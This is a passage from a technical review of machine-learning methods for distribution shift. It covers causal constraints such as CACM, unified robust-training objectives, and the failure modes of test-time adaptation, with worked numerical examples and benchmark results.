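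Research on selectors for numerical optimization gives another reason to stay within the tested range. The selectors in *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models* (2026) sometimes learned to recommend the same algorithm almost every time. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) found that in all 36 conditions tested, predictions for unseen functions were worse than guessing the average.

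If Salaudeen and colleagues are right that many popular benchmarks contain no harmful shift in spurious correlations, the nearest-benchmark rule also has fewer benchmarks worth copying from than it seems. *CausalShift* (2026) instead tries to connect diagnosing a shift with selecting a method in one software framework. Its premise is that people usually start adapting a model before they have found out why its performance dropped. It is meant to work without a fully specified causal graph, the diagram of what influences what in the data.

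## The case for choosing by how the data came about

OOD-Chameleon's descriptor for the cows and camels records that background and animal agree in 90% of the photographs, but not why. Farmers may put cows on grass because cows eat it, a wet climate may favour both grass and cattle farming, or a photo site may keep mainly typical-looking pictures. Some researchers argue that the right method depends on which explanation is true, and that the dataset's statistics may not show which one it is.

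### Causes, effects and independence

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. It implies claims about which variables are independent. A ⊥ B means that knowing A gives no information about B, and A ⊥ B | C means that this holds when C is fixed, that is, among cases with the same value of C. In a chain (A → C → B) or a fork (A ← C → B), A and B are associated, but fixing C makes them independent. In a collider (A → C ← B), A and B are independent but become associated when C is fixed. For example, rain and a sprinkler both wet a lawn, so if the lawn is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on.

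Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, asked whether it matters if a model predicts effects from causes (causal prediction) or causes from effects (anticausal prediction). Recognizing handwritten digits is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. The researchers assume that the mechanism P(effect|cause) contains no information about P(cause). Under this assumption, a change in the inputs gives no reason to expect P(Y|X) to change in causal prediction. In anticausal prediction, P(X|Y) stays stable and P(Y|X) depends on the class frequencies. Logit adjustment is designed for this situation.

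The assumption also implies that unlabelled inputs should not help in causal prediction, since they only give information about P(X). Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against published regression results. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets they judged anticausal (p = 0.016) and made little difference on the nine they judged causal (p = 0.65). This is modest support, because there were few datasets and their classification was a matter of judgement.

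### Matching the penalty to the direction

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, applied the distinction to spurious correlations. They want a model f whose prediction stays the same when an irrelevant attribute Z changes:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

Here X(z) is what the input would have been if Z were z. Nobody observes the same review in both a cheerful and a gloomy tone, so they derived conditions that can be tested on ordinary data. If the label causes the input, f must satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. If the input causes the label and a hidden common cause links Z and Y, f must satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z.

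Each condition gives a training penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are the same. The marginal penalty compares the model's outputs for different values of Z, and the conditional penalty does so within each class.

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on Amazon reviews, with sentiment as the spurious attribute. Predicting whether readers found a review helpful is causal, because they vote after reading the text, while predicting whether the product is clothing is anticausal, because the product shapes the text. On both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal direction gave the most robust accuracy when the link between sentiment and label changed. On the anticausal task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty did.

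### Four relations between attribute and label

*Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) extends this approach to several attributes shifting at once. X_c denotes the causal features, the unobserved part of the input that should determine the prediction, such as the animal's shape. The image X depends on both X_c and the attributes A. In the paper's main graph, X_c causes the label Y, and a supplement reverses that arrow. The table gives the constraints for each relation, with examples from the cows and camels.

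| Relation of A to Y | Example | Valid if X_c causes Y | Valid if Y causes X_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Time of day varies regardless of the animal | X_c ⊥ A and X_c ⊥ A \| Y | X_c ⊥ A and X_c ⊥ A \| Y |
| Causal | Farmers choose the ground to suit the animal | X_c ⊥ A \| Y | X_c ⊥ A \| Y |
| Confounded | Climate affects both the ground and the choice of animal | X_c ⊥ A | X_c ⊥ A \| Y |
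| Selected | A site keeps mainly typical pictures | X_c ⊥ A \| Y | X_c ⊥ A \| Y |

The constraints follow from the three graph patterns. If Y causes the attribute A, the graph contains the chain X_c → Y → A, and fixing Y makes X_c and A independent. If Y and A share a common cause C, and X_c causes Y, the path is X_c → Y ← C → A. Y is a collider on this path, so X_c and A are independent until Y is fixed. Under selection, inclusion in the dataset is a collider between Y and A. Since the dataset contains only selected examples, X_c and A are associated unless Y is also fixed.

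If the causal features differ between domains, for example because each country has its own breeds, the constraints hold only within a domain. They then become X_c ⊥ A | E or X_c ⊥ A | Y, E, where E is the domain.

Many existing methods impose one independence constraint on the model's features φ, usually with the domain E as the attribute. CORAL, DANN and MMD enforce φ ⊥ E. C-MMD and CDANN enforce the same independence within each label Y, written φ ⊥ E | Y. IRM and VREx enforce Y ⊥ E | φ, which VREx does by penalizing differences in loss between domains.

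### Why no fixed constraint always works

When X_c causes Y, the constraint X_c ⊥ A is wrong for causal and selected attributes, and X_c ⊥ A | Y is wrong for confounded ones. Kaur and colleagues also prove that if a model violates a constraint that X_c satisfies, its loss is higher on some distribution that the graph allows. Any method that always enforces the same constraint therefore fails to keep its loss stable on some dataset, even with only one attribute. They suggest that this may explain the inconsistent rankings that Wiles and colleagues found.

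The theorem depends on the direction of the arrow between X_c and Y. If the label causes the features (the anticausal case), X_c ⊥ A | Y is valid for all four relations, and X_c ⊥ A | Y, E remains valid when the causal features vary by domain. The conditional constraint is therefore a reasonable default for someone who is confident of this direction but does not know how the attribute became linked to the label. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), classifiers more often seemed to solve anticausal problems.

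The theorem also does not show how often a fixed method fails in practice. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* compared IRM with standard training on three text datasets, each with causal, confounded and selected shortcuts. When the shortcut reversed at test time, IRM was 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate in all nine cases, but it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training data.

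These conditions suited IRM because the shortcut's strength differed between the two training environments, while the confounder's effect on the label stayed the same and the classes were balanced. The researchers constructed the shortcuts and trained only a linear classifier on a frozen language model. They also used biographies in which gender is naturally associated with profession, resampled so that the association reversed at test time. IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%. Having training environments that expose a shortcut's instability may therefore matter more than knowing how the shortcut arose.

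### Two explanations for the same counts

Suppose a model must predict from a review's text whether readers found it helpful, and the causal feature is how detailed the review is. Some reviews have a badge that appears in the text. Of 1,000 reviews, half are detailed, and the counts are as follows:

| | Badge | No badge |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 350 | 150 |
| Unhelpful | 150 | 350 |

One explanation is that the site awards badges for helpfulness. Readers find 400 of the 500 detailed reviews and 100 of the 500 short ones helpful. The site gives a badge to 70% of the helpful reviews and 30% of the others. Whether or not they have a badge, 80% of the helpful reviews and 20% of the others are detailed, so X_c ⊥ A | Y holds. But 62% of reviews with a badge are detailed, compared with 38% of those without, so X_c ⊥ A is false. The marginal penalty would therefore penalize a model for judging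 reviews by their detail.

Alternatively, the badge marks book reviews, which make up half the total, and book buyers vote more generously. They find all 250 detailed book reviews helpful, and 100 of the 250 short ones. Buyers of other products find 150 of 250 detailed reviews helpful and none of the short ones. The four counts are the same as before, and 400 of the 500 detailed reviews are again helpful. But now half of the reviews with a badge are detailed, and so are half of those without, so X_c ⊥ A holds. Among helpful reviews, 71% are detailed if they have a badge and 100% if they don't, so the conditional penalty would be the wrong one.

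The group counts would be the same under either explanation, so the three shift measures in OOD-Chameleon's descriptor would also be the same. Someone who could measure detail could tell the explanations apart, but detail is the feature the model has yet to learn. It would be much easier to ask the site how it awards badges.

### CACM

Kaur and colleagues turned the idea into a method called Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM). The user states how each attribute relates to the label, or supplies a causal graph, and the method derives the constraints. It then trains the model to minimize

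classification loss + Σ_A λ_A · Penalty_A

where λ_A sets the strength of the penalty for attribute A. For a causal attribute, the penalty adds up the MMD between the model's outputs for each pair of attribute values, within each class and domain.

The CACM experiments used three image datasets: MNIST, small NORB and Waterbirds. In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of cases in the two training domains but only 10% in the test domain. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so no model that ignores colour can be expected to exceed 75% accuracy. Rotated MNIST turns the digits by a different angle in each domain. Small NORB has photographs of toys in five categories, where lighting is correlated with category and the camera's angle around the toy (azimuth) varies by domain. Waterbirds was used in its original form and in a second version that darkens some training images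 and adds rain to all test images. Colour, lighting and background are causal attributes here, while rotation, azimuth and weather are independent.

The table compares CACM with standard training and the best of 14 other methods. Waterbirds figures are worst-group accuracies, and the rest are average accuracies.

| Shift | Standard training | Best other method | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, colour | 30.9% | 50.0% (IRM) | 70.4% |
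| MNIST, rotation | 61.9% | 62.5% (CORAL) | 62.4% |
| MNIST, both | 25.2% | 49.3% (IB-IRM) | 54.1% |
| small NORB, lighting | 65.5% | 66.7% (IRM) | 85.4% |
| small NORB, azimuth | 78.6% | 80.4% (Mixup) | 80.5% |
| small NORB, both | 64.0% | 64.2% (MLDG) | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds, background | 66.0% | 78.5% (DANN) | 84.5% |
| Waterbirds, background and weather | 37.0% | 64.7% (Mixup) | 70.5% |

CACM's large gains came on attributes correlated with the label. For rotation and azimuth, it did about as well as the best alternative, as expected, since MMD, CORAL and DANN already impose the right constraint for those attributes.

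CACM's lead on colour and lighting could come partly from extra information, because it received these attribute labels and the other methods did not. To test this on a synthetic dataset, Kaur and colleagues gave the other methods the same information by treating each attribute value as a domain. The best of them still reached only 75.0%, compared with 89.3% for CACM.

The Waterbirds result is less convincing. GroupDRO reached only 70.4% in this comparison, but 84.8% in the published results Bell and colleagues compiled. CACM's 84.5% is therefore no better than a simpler method has achieved with background labels and no causal graph.

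### Using the wrong constraint

Kaur and colleagues also applied four different constraints to the lighting shift in small NORB:

| Constraint | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| X_c ⊥ A | 72.7% |
| X_c ⊥ A \| E | 76.2% |
| X_c ⊥ A \| Y | 79.7% |
| X_c ⊥ A \| Y, E (correct) | 85.4% |

The best wrong constraint reached 79.7% accuracy. It is wrong only because each domain contains different toys, which makes the causal features depend on the domain. On Colored MNIST, where the digits in every domain come from the same distribution, also conditioning on the domain raised accuracy only from 69.7% to 70.4%.

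All three wrong constraints still beat standard training, which scored 65.5%. With a well-chosen penalty strength, even a mistaken constraint on a recorded attribute can be better than none. But as the penalty strength λ rose from 1 to 100, accuracy under the wrong constraint X_c ⊥ A | E fell below 40%, while accuracy under the correct constraint stayed about the same.

In the test where both lighting and azimuth shifted, the researchers assigned the relations incorrectly by swapping the two attributes' roles. CACM's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.1%, only about a point above standard training.

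### Finding the relation

Data can show whether an attribute is independent of the label. Distinguishing the other three relations requires several domains and strong assumptions: the user has recorded every attribute, all the attributes correlated with the label have the same relation to it, and the causal features do not vary with the domain. Under these conditions, Kaur and colleagues give two tests:

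1. If Y ⊥ E | A, the relation is selected.
2. Otherwise, if X ⊥ E | A, Y, the relation is causal. If this fails too, it is confounded.

The second test works because images with the same label and attribute have the same distribution in every domain if the attribute is causal, but not if it is confounded. In the confounded case, fixing the label and the attribute creates an association between the domain and the causal features.

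If the causal features also vary with the domain, no test on the observed data can separate the three relations, so a person must decide which one holds. Kaur and colleagues argue that this is easier than drawing a full causal graph, and classify several real datasets using what is known about how they were collected. In satellite images, for example, they treat the year as independent of land use and the region as confounded, because some regions are over-represented for certain kinds of land use.

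Such judgements can be debatable. In CivilComments, the researchers treat the demographic groups mentioned in a comment as confounded with toxicity. The right constraint is unconditional if the wording leads annotators to call a comment toxic, but conditional if the label is the writer's hostility, which produces the wording. The researchers' image experiments avoid this problem because the constraints for causal and independent attributes are the same in both causal directions.

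### One signature, several remedies

Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, make a similar argument about diagnosing failures. They imagine a sepsis model that works at one hospital but fails at another where the inputs have a different distribution. The standard correction, importance weighting, gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones. It does not help here because the hospitals use different monitors, which produce different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

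More generally, P(Y|X) can change because the disease mechanism changed, because a hidden common cause became more or less frequent, or because the hospital admits different patients. These causes produce the same statistical signature but require different remedies. In their framework, developers therefore define the prediction task, describe the causes of possible shifts, and check what is feasible before choosing a method.

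They apply it to three clinical problems. Dermatologists often draw marks around suspicious moles, and a melanoma model may learn to rely on the marks. Since marking habits vary between clinics, the authors suggest editing the marks out of training images or training across clinics with different habits. In the dementia example, some clinics prescribe donepezil early and others only when symptoms are advanced, so a prescription indicates different stages of disease at different clinics. The authors recommend leaving the prescription out and relying on the biomarker p-tau217, unless data from the new clinic are available for reweighting.

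The third problem is heart failure readmission, where hospital admission is a collider. Severe asthma and heart failure are unrelated in the example's population, but either can lead to admission. Patients admitted without asthma therefore tend to have worse heart failure than those admitted with it, so asthma looks protective. Weighting each patient by 1/P(admitted | asthma, heart failure) removes this effect, but it requires data on people who were not admitted.

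These worked examples involve no trained models, so they illustrate the reasoning but don't measure any gain in accuracy. The melanoma example also does not fit any of Kaur and colleagues' four relations. Doctors mark a mole because of how it looks, so the causal graph has an arrow directly from the causal features to the attribute. Marked moles look more suspicious on average, even among moles with the same diagnosis, so forcing the model's features to be independent of the marks would discard useful information. Given the full graph, CACM would find no valid constraint for the marks.

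### Hidden causes

CACM can correct only for recorded attributes. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) argues that unrecorded common causes are pervasive in real data and often break the assumptions behind invariant methods. In one of its simulations, Y rises with X in every environment, but a hidden variable shifts the environments so that the pooled data slope downwards. A regression on X alone learns the downward slope, and IRM, VREx and GroupDRO behave similarly. Adding summary statistics of each environment recovers the upward slope.

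They also compared methods on tabular data, such as records for predicting hospital readmission and food-stamp use. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, averaged 77.0% OOD accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a standard neural network, 72.3% for GroupDRO, 64.9% for IRM and 63.1% for VREx. Restricting XGBoost to clearly causal inputs lowered its OOD accuracy to 69.9%. Non-causal inputs can evidently be useful, perhaps because they carry information about hidden causes.

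This is a serious objection to discarding everything that is not causal, but weaker evidence against choosing constraints by causal relation. The accuracies are averages over five random settings, which disadvantages methods such as IRM that depend heavily on tuning. Reddy and colleagues infer hidden confounding from several types of shift occurring at once, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

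Hidden common causes do not always favour standard training either. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied provenance shift, where the link between a label and the source of the data changes while the frequency of each stays the same. During standard training, worst-group accuracy on the shifted data rose slowly or fell, and it never approached the in-distribution level, even when the researchers used the test distribution to choose when to stop. Average accuracy on tabular benchmarks can hide this kind of failure.

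### Necessary constraints and favourable tests

Even the right constraint does not guarantee a good model. A model that gives the same answer for every input satisfies both X_c ⊥ A and X_c ⊥ A | Y. Veitch and colleagues saw this on MultiNLI when the conditional penalty was too strong: the model predicted one label for every input, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero. The classification loss normally prevents this, but it does not ensure that the remaining features are causal.

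The experiments also cover less than the theory. Kaur and colleagues' image tests use coloured or rotated digits, photographs of toys, and birds pasted onto backgrounds, all with causal or independent attributes. They tested confounded and selected attributes only on synthetic data with two input features. The constraint the theory predicted did work better, but nobody had to work out how the attributes related to the label from a messy data collection process.

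Finally, Kaur and colleagues tuned every method on validation data from the test distribution, which a user facing an unseen shift would not have. This can matter a lot. In DomainBed, IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST almost disappeared when the validation data came from the training domains. CACM might suffer less, because the correct constraint on small NORB worked about equally well for every λ tried. A user who guesses the relation wrongly loses that advantage, and validation data from the training domains may not reveal the mistake.

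## The case for combining methods or adapting after deployment

Standard training, OOD-Chameleon and CACM each depend on an assumption about the shift, and each can perform badly when that assumption is wrong. If nobody can foresee the shift, a developer may do better by building several protections into the same model, or adjusting the model once deployment data arrive, than by relying on one method chosen in advance.

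### One objective for many methods

Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, write a large family of robustness methods as a single training objective. It picks the model h that minimizes

Φ_{Q ∈ U(P_ref)} E_{(x,y)∼Q} [ℓ(h(x), y)]

The reference distribution P_ref is the training data, possibly altered. The ambiguity set U(P_ref) contains the distributions Q within a chosen distance of P_ref. Φ resolves the ambiguity by taking either the worst case, the Q with the highest loss, or the best case, the Q with the lowest. Known methods correspond to particular choices:

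| Method | Reference distribution | Ambiguity set | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Training data | Only the reference | Not needed |
| Label smoothing | Training data with softened labels, such as 95% cow and 5% camel | Only the reference | Not needed |
| Mixup | Blends of two examples and their labels | Only the reference | Not needed |
| DRO (distributionally robust optimization) | Training data | All distributions within a set distance | Worst case |
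| GroupDRO | Training data | Other mixes of the same groups | Worst case |
| Label relaxation | Training data | Labels softened up to a limit | Best case |

Worst-case training suits shifts that happen after training, while best-case training suits errors already in the data. For example, if a few photographs of cows are labeled "camel", best-case training lets the model discount those labels instead of learning them.

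The framework also shows that some methods are settings of the same dial. Hanselle and colleagues combine the average losses ℓ_g of the groups, which have shares p_g, into

τ · log Σ_g p_g exp(ℓ_g / τ)

The background rule for cows and camels is wrong on every photograph in two groups that make up 10% of the data. With error as the loss, the formula gives 0.10 for a very large τ, which is the average that standard training minimizes. It gives 0.25 at τ = 0.5 and approaches 1, the GroupDRO objective, as τ approaches 0. On Waterbirds, an intermediate τ reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 76.6% for standard training and 79.7% at the GroupDRO extreme. With three runs each, the lead over GroupDRO is within the noise.

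### When a combination adds nothing

Combining two methods helps only if the second changes the solution in a way that retuning the first could not. Hanselle and colleagues work this out exactly for linear least squares, which fits a linear model by minimizing squared error.

Mixup has no effect there. The model's error on a blend of two examples is the same blend of its two errors, and averaging over all blends gives

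R_Mixup = (1 − 2c) · R_ERM + 2c · (mean error)²

where R_ERM is the average squared error on the original data and c, which is below ½, depends on how Mixup draws the blends. The best-fitting line already has a mean error of zero, so it minimizes both terms. Label smoothing with strength α multiplies labels of −1 and +1 by 1 − α, which multiplies the whole solution by 1 − α. Adding Mixup to label smoothing therefore gives the same model as label smoothing alone, and the combination is redundant.

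Combining label smoothing with input noise can shrink a model's coefficients in a way that neither method can alone. Adding random noise with variance γ to the inputs multiplies the coefficient of a feature with variance v by v/(v + γ). For two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 1, noise with γ = 1 keeps 80% of the first coefficient and 50% of the second. Adding label smoothing with α = 0.1 multiplies both by 0.9, which leaves 72% and 45%. Noise alone would require a γ of about 1.56 to give 72% and about 1.22 to give 45%, so no single γ gives both. Label smoothing alone can't give both either, because it shrinks the two coefficients by the same factor.

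Mixup is no longer redundant outside this setting. For example, standard training fits the model y = b + wx² exactly to the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), giving y = x². Mixup can blend the two outer points into (0, 1), which contradicts (0, 0), so the best fit changes. Hanselle and colleagues give a similar example for logistic regression. Finding out whether a combination adds anything for neural networks therefore requires testing it.

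### What combining gained

Hanselle and colleagues ran these tests on images and on human preferences. For images, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which adds corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. They used five techniques: input noise, Mixup, label smoothing, extra weight on examples with high loss, and W-DRO, which shifts each training image slightly in the direction that raises the loss most. They trained classifiers with all 32 combinations of these techniques, including one with no technique, and gave each combination the same tuning budget.

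HH-RLHF contains human judgements about which of two AI replies is better. Developers use such judgements to train reward models, which score replies and guide the training of language models. Hanselle and colleagues trained a reward model on helpfulness comparisons and tested it on harmlessness comparisons. The table gives error rates, and each column heading names the data used to choose the settings.

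| | CIFAR-10-C: clean images | CIFAR-10-C: other corruptions | CIFAR-10-C: same corruptions | HH-RLHF: helpfulness | HH-RLHF: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.1% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| W-DRO | 19.5% | 16.7% | 14.2% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| Input noise | 25.0% | 22.4% | 20.9% | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Single method chosen by validation | 24.4% | 16.7% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 38.6% |
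| Combination chosen by validation | 24.0% | 14.8% | 12.2% | 47.4% | 32.1% |

No method was best throughout. W-DRO had the lowest error on images, and input noise had the lowest on preferences. Even on images, W-DRO raised error by 6.2 points under changed contrast and by 2.6 points under fog. The best combination for a given corruption often changed when the goal was well-calibrated confidence instead of low error.

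The combination chosen by validation had a lower error than the single method chosen by validation in every column, but by only 0.4 and 0.6 points in the two columns where the validation data came from the training distribution. In those two columns, always using W-DRO would have been better than either choice. Ordinary validation data barely separated good combinations from bad ones. In one set of runs, the combination with the lowest validation loss (0.176) had a 16.7% error rate on corrupted images, while the tilt alone had a validation loss of 0.179 and an error rate of 24.7%.

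Validating on other types of corruption is more realistic for an unseen shift, since a developer can simulate some shifts without knowing which one will occur. It lowered the error of the chosen combination from 24.0% to 14.8%, mostly because the error on noise fell from about 45% to 22%. In one of three repeats, validating this way did slightly worse than clean validation on weather and digital corruptions.

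The best evidence for combining methods comes from using all of them at once. Models trained with all five techniques, with strengths set on clean validation images, averaged 16.2% error over five runs, compared with 24.6% for standard training. This approach required no choice between methods and no access to corrupted images. However, it depended on including W-DRO, since no combination without it got below 22.8% error.

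The HH-RLHF results are harder to apply. Standard training on helpfulness transferred almost nothing to harmlessness, with an error rate close to the 50% expected from guessing between two replies. The combination that reached 32.1% error needed about 21,000 labelled harmlessness comparisons for validation, and anyone with that many could train on them instead. The reward model also used features from a frozen network already trained on HH-RLHF, so the test measures the effect of the shift only on the small scorer on top.

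### Adapting to unlabelled inputs

Unlabelled deployment inputs can make a worst-case method more specific to the deployment setting. Kim, Jo and colleagues (*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, 2026) centre the ambiguity set on those inputs instead of the training inputs. They let P(Y|X) be any nearby mixture of classifiers fitted to different parts of the training data. They report the largest gains when deployment inputs are scarce. The user still has to choose how far the input distribution and the mixture may vary.

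Test-time adaptation goes further and changes the model while it is in use. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared BN-Adapt, which recomputes the network's normalization statistics on each new batch of inputs, with Tent, which also takes a small training step to lower the entropy of the predictions:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. A prediction of 50% cow and 50% camel has an entropy of 0.69, and one of 90% and 10% has 0.33, so Tent pushes the model towards confident answers. It adjusts only the scale and offset that follow each normalization.

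On CIFAR-10-C, with batches of 200 images, BN-Adapt raised accuracy by 12.2 points on average and Tent by 13.3. Most of Tent's gain therefore came from re-estimating the batch normalization statistics rather than from minimizing entropy. At the highest severity, Tent raised accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4%. Each method lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, all mild shifts where the original model was already at least 90% accurate.

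### Where adaptation does harm

These are favourable conditions, with large batches and one corruption at a time. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, tested four adaptation methods in 675 simulated deployments with varying class frequencies and image orders. Leaving the model unadapted was best in about half. They designed some of the deployments to be difficult, so this figure is not an estimate of how often adaptation fails in practice.

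Label shift can make the adjustment move the threshold in the wrong direction. Suppose a classifier gives cows scores around +2 and camels around −2, with a standard deviation of 1, and separates them at 0. It is wrong 2.3% of the time. In a new country, the average score is 1.2. If a new camera has raised every score by 1.2 and the classes are balanced, the error rises to 10.6%, and moving the threshold to 1.2 brings it back to 2.3%. But if each class's scores are unchanged and 80% of the animals are cows, the average is also 1.2, and moving the threshold to 1.2 raises the error from 2.3% to 17%. The best threshold in that case is about −0.35.

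Small batches make the estimated average noisier. Jhawar and Wang prove that, with balanced classes, this kind of recentring helps only if the shift exceeds a critical size. In the example, that size is roughly 2.24/√n for a batch of n images, or 0.22 for 100 images and 0.45 for 25.

The order of the images matters because the statistics of a batch containing only cows reflect the cows, whichever camera took the images. When Jhawar and Wang changed only the order, the best of the five options (the four methods or no adaptation) changed in 157 of 270 pairs of deployments.

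Adapting a model to one image at a time can ruin its accuracy. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven methods 100 times each on foggy ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell below 5% in all of Tent's runs, 66 of DeYO's, 62 of SaTeen's and 33 of ReCAP's. All four minimize entropy, so once the model becomes confident in a wrong answer, later updates reinforce that answer until the model predicts only a few classes.

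Hwang and colleagues propose OriTTA, which adapts the model toward fixed targets taken from the original classifier and resets it when its predictions collapse. OriTTA averaged 59.0% accuracy on fog and never collapsed. Two older methods that filter out uncertain images, EATA and SAR, also avoided collapse on fog but were less accurate. When 15 corruptions followed one another without a reset between them, OriTTA averaged 40.8%, the next best method 27.3% and Tent 1.3%.

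A short test can miss this problem. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse over 256 batches. But in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) found that errors still accumulate in a widely used stabilizing scheme, mostly on streams longer than the usual benchmarks.

Under a spurious correlation, a model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy even before adaptation. A model that relies on the background classifies a camel on grass as a cow with high confidence, and minimizing entropy raises that confidence further. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) found this problem on Waterbirds, where entropy-based adaptation lowered accuracy. In the worst group, the most confident quarter of predictions was less accurate than the others.

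The same method can also help on one dataset and fail on another. In *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025), a method called SHOT raised the score on Camelyon17 from 62.3% to 80.3% but lowered it on CivilComments from 55.4% to 13.9%, even though the researchers chose its settings using test labels. SHOT probably failed on CivilComments partly because it encourages predictions to spread evenly over the classes, while most of the comments are not toxic. The paper's own method raised the CivilComments score to 71.8%, so adaptation can still help when there is a spurious correlation.

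Some limits on adaptation come from the model or the hardware. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) found no consistent benefit from Tent on CLIP, possibly because CLIP's image encoder has no batch normalization to adjust. *Tempora* (2026) evaluates methods under time limits. If adapting to one batch takes two and a half times the interval between batches, the method doesn't adapt to the next two, and a fallback model makes the predictions for them.

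### Tuning without labels

Every adaptation method has settings, such as the size of its training steps, but deployment inputs come without labels for tuning them. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing these settings. The table gives Tent's accuracy with batches of ten images.

| | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C | DomainNet-126 |
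|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.6% | 18.0% | 54.7% |
| Settings with the lowest entropy | 5.3% | 1.5% | 8.2% |
| Settings with the best accuracy on source data | 59.9% | 28.0% | 49.9% |
| Settings chosen with 100 deployment labels | 59.2% | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| Best settings in hindsight | 60.2% | 31.4% | 52.2% |

Entropy fails as a selection rule because Tent already minimizes it, and a model that gives every image the same label with full confidence has an entropy of zero. Entropy can also mislead in less extreme cases. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reports two runs of DeYO that differed only in random seed. One reached 45.1% accuracy with an entropy of 0.247, while the other reached 34.6% with a slightly lower entropy of 0.241.

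A related technique leaves the model unchanged, classifies several crops of an image, and keeps the most confident (lowest-entropy) predictions. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, studied images that this technique gets wrong even though the model classifies at least one crop correctly. On those images, entropy ranked the correct crops no better than chance.

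Accuracy on source data, meaning data from the training distribution, is a safer guide for choosing settings. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) found that choosing settings this way usually gives results close to the best, because adaptation often strengthens the linear relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. This method also avoided collapse in the table. But like any in-distribution test, it can fail to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut.

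Settings that work on one stream may also fail on a longer one. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR100-C stream ten times, Tent's accuracy fell to 28.7% with settings tuned on another dataset, compared with 60.4% with the best settings. On DomainNet-126, even the best settings left Tent less accurate than the unadapted model, so whether to adapt can matter more than how the method is tuned.

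Jhawar and Wang tested selectors that make this decision from unlabelled data. On DomainNet-126, a selector based on entropy scored 4.9 points below the best choice, while never adapting scored 1.9 below. A selector that used 11 statistics of how the original model's outputs changed over the stream scored only 0.03 below. However, they deliberately designed this test so that the order of the stream mattered. In a separate CIFAR-100-C experiment with randomized deployments, a larger set of order statistics did no better than measures that ignore order.

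### Ensembles and a few deployment labels

An ensemble averages or votes over several models, so it needs no updates during use and cannot collapse in this way. Suppose the background rule votes with two undersampled models that are each right 80% of the time in every group. If the two models err independently, the majority is right on 96% of cows on grass, where only one of them has to be right, and on 64% of cows on sand, where both do. Its average accuracy is 93% in a deployment that resembles the training data and 80% on the balanced test set. A single undersampled model gets 80% on both, so the ensemble matches or beats it on average accuracy, but the ensemble's worst-group accuracy is 16 points lower. In practice both models would train on the same 30 cows on sand, so their errors would overlap and the group accuracies would be closer to 80%.

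*StableTTA* (2026) points out that ensembles need several forward passes, so five equally large models take about five times as much computation per prediction as one. Averaging the models' weights, as CLIPood does, avoids the extra computation but works only for networks similar enough to average.

Labels from deployment are more informative than any number of extra models. In most of the experiments by Cygert and colleagues, 100 randomly chosen labelled images were enough to pick settings within one point of the best. Such labels are also useful for refitting just the model's last layer, as DFR does. In a country where background and animal are unrelated, about 50 of 100 random photographs would break the shortcut, half as many as in the training set of 1,000.

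Retraining on labels from the original source works best with balanced groups. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) tries to avoid the need for attribute labels by inferring environments in which the groups appear in different proportions. Someone must collect deployment labels after the shift has begun, which may be too late for a medical model, and these labels go out of date if the data keep changing. Examples used for retraining also cannot provide an unbiased test of the retrained model.

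Combining methods or adapting after deployment mostly replaces the choice of method with a choice of hyperparameters and validation data. In experiments by Hanselle and colleagues, changing the validation data lowered the error of the chosen combination by 9 points on images and 15 on preferences, while combining methods instead of picking one gained at most 2 points on images and 6.5 on preferences. Using several mild protections at once comes closest to removing the choice, but the evidence comes from one image benchmark, and someone still had to decide which protections to include.

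## Can the type of shift be identified, and from what data?

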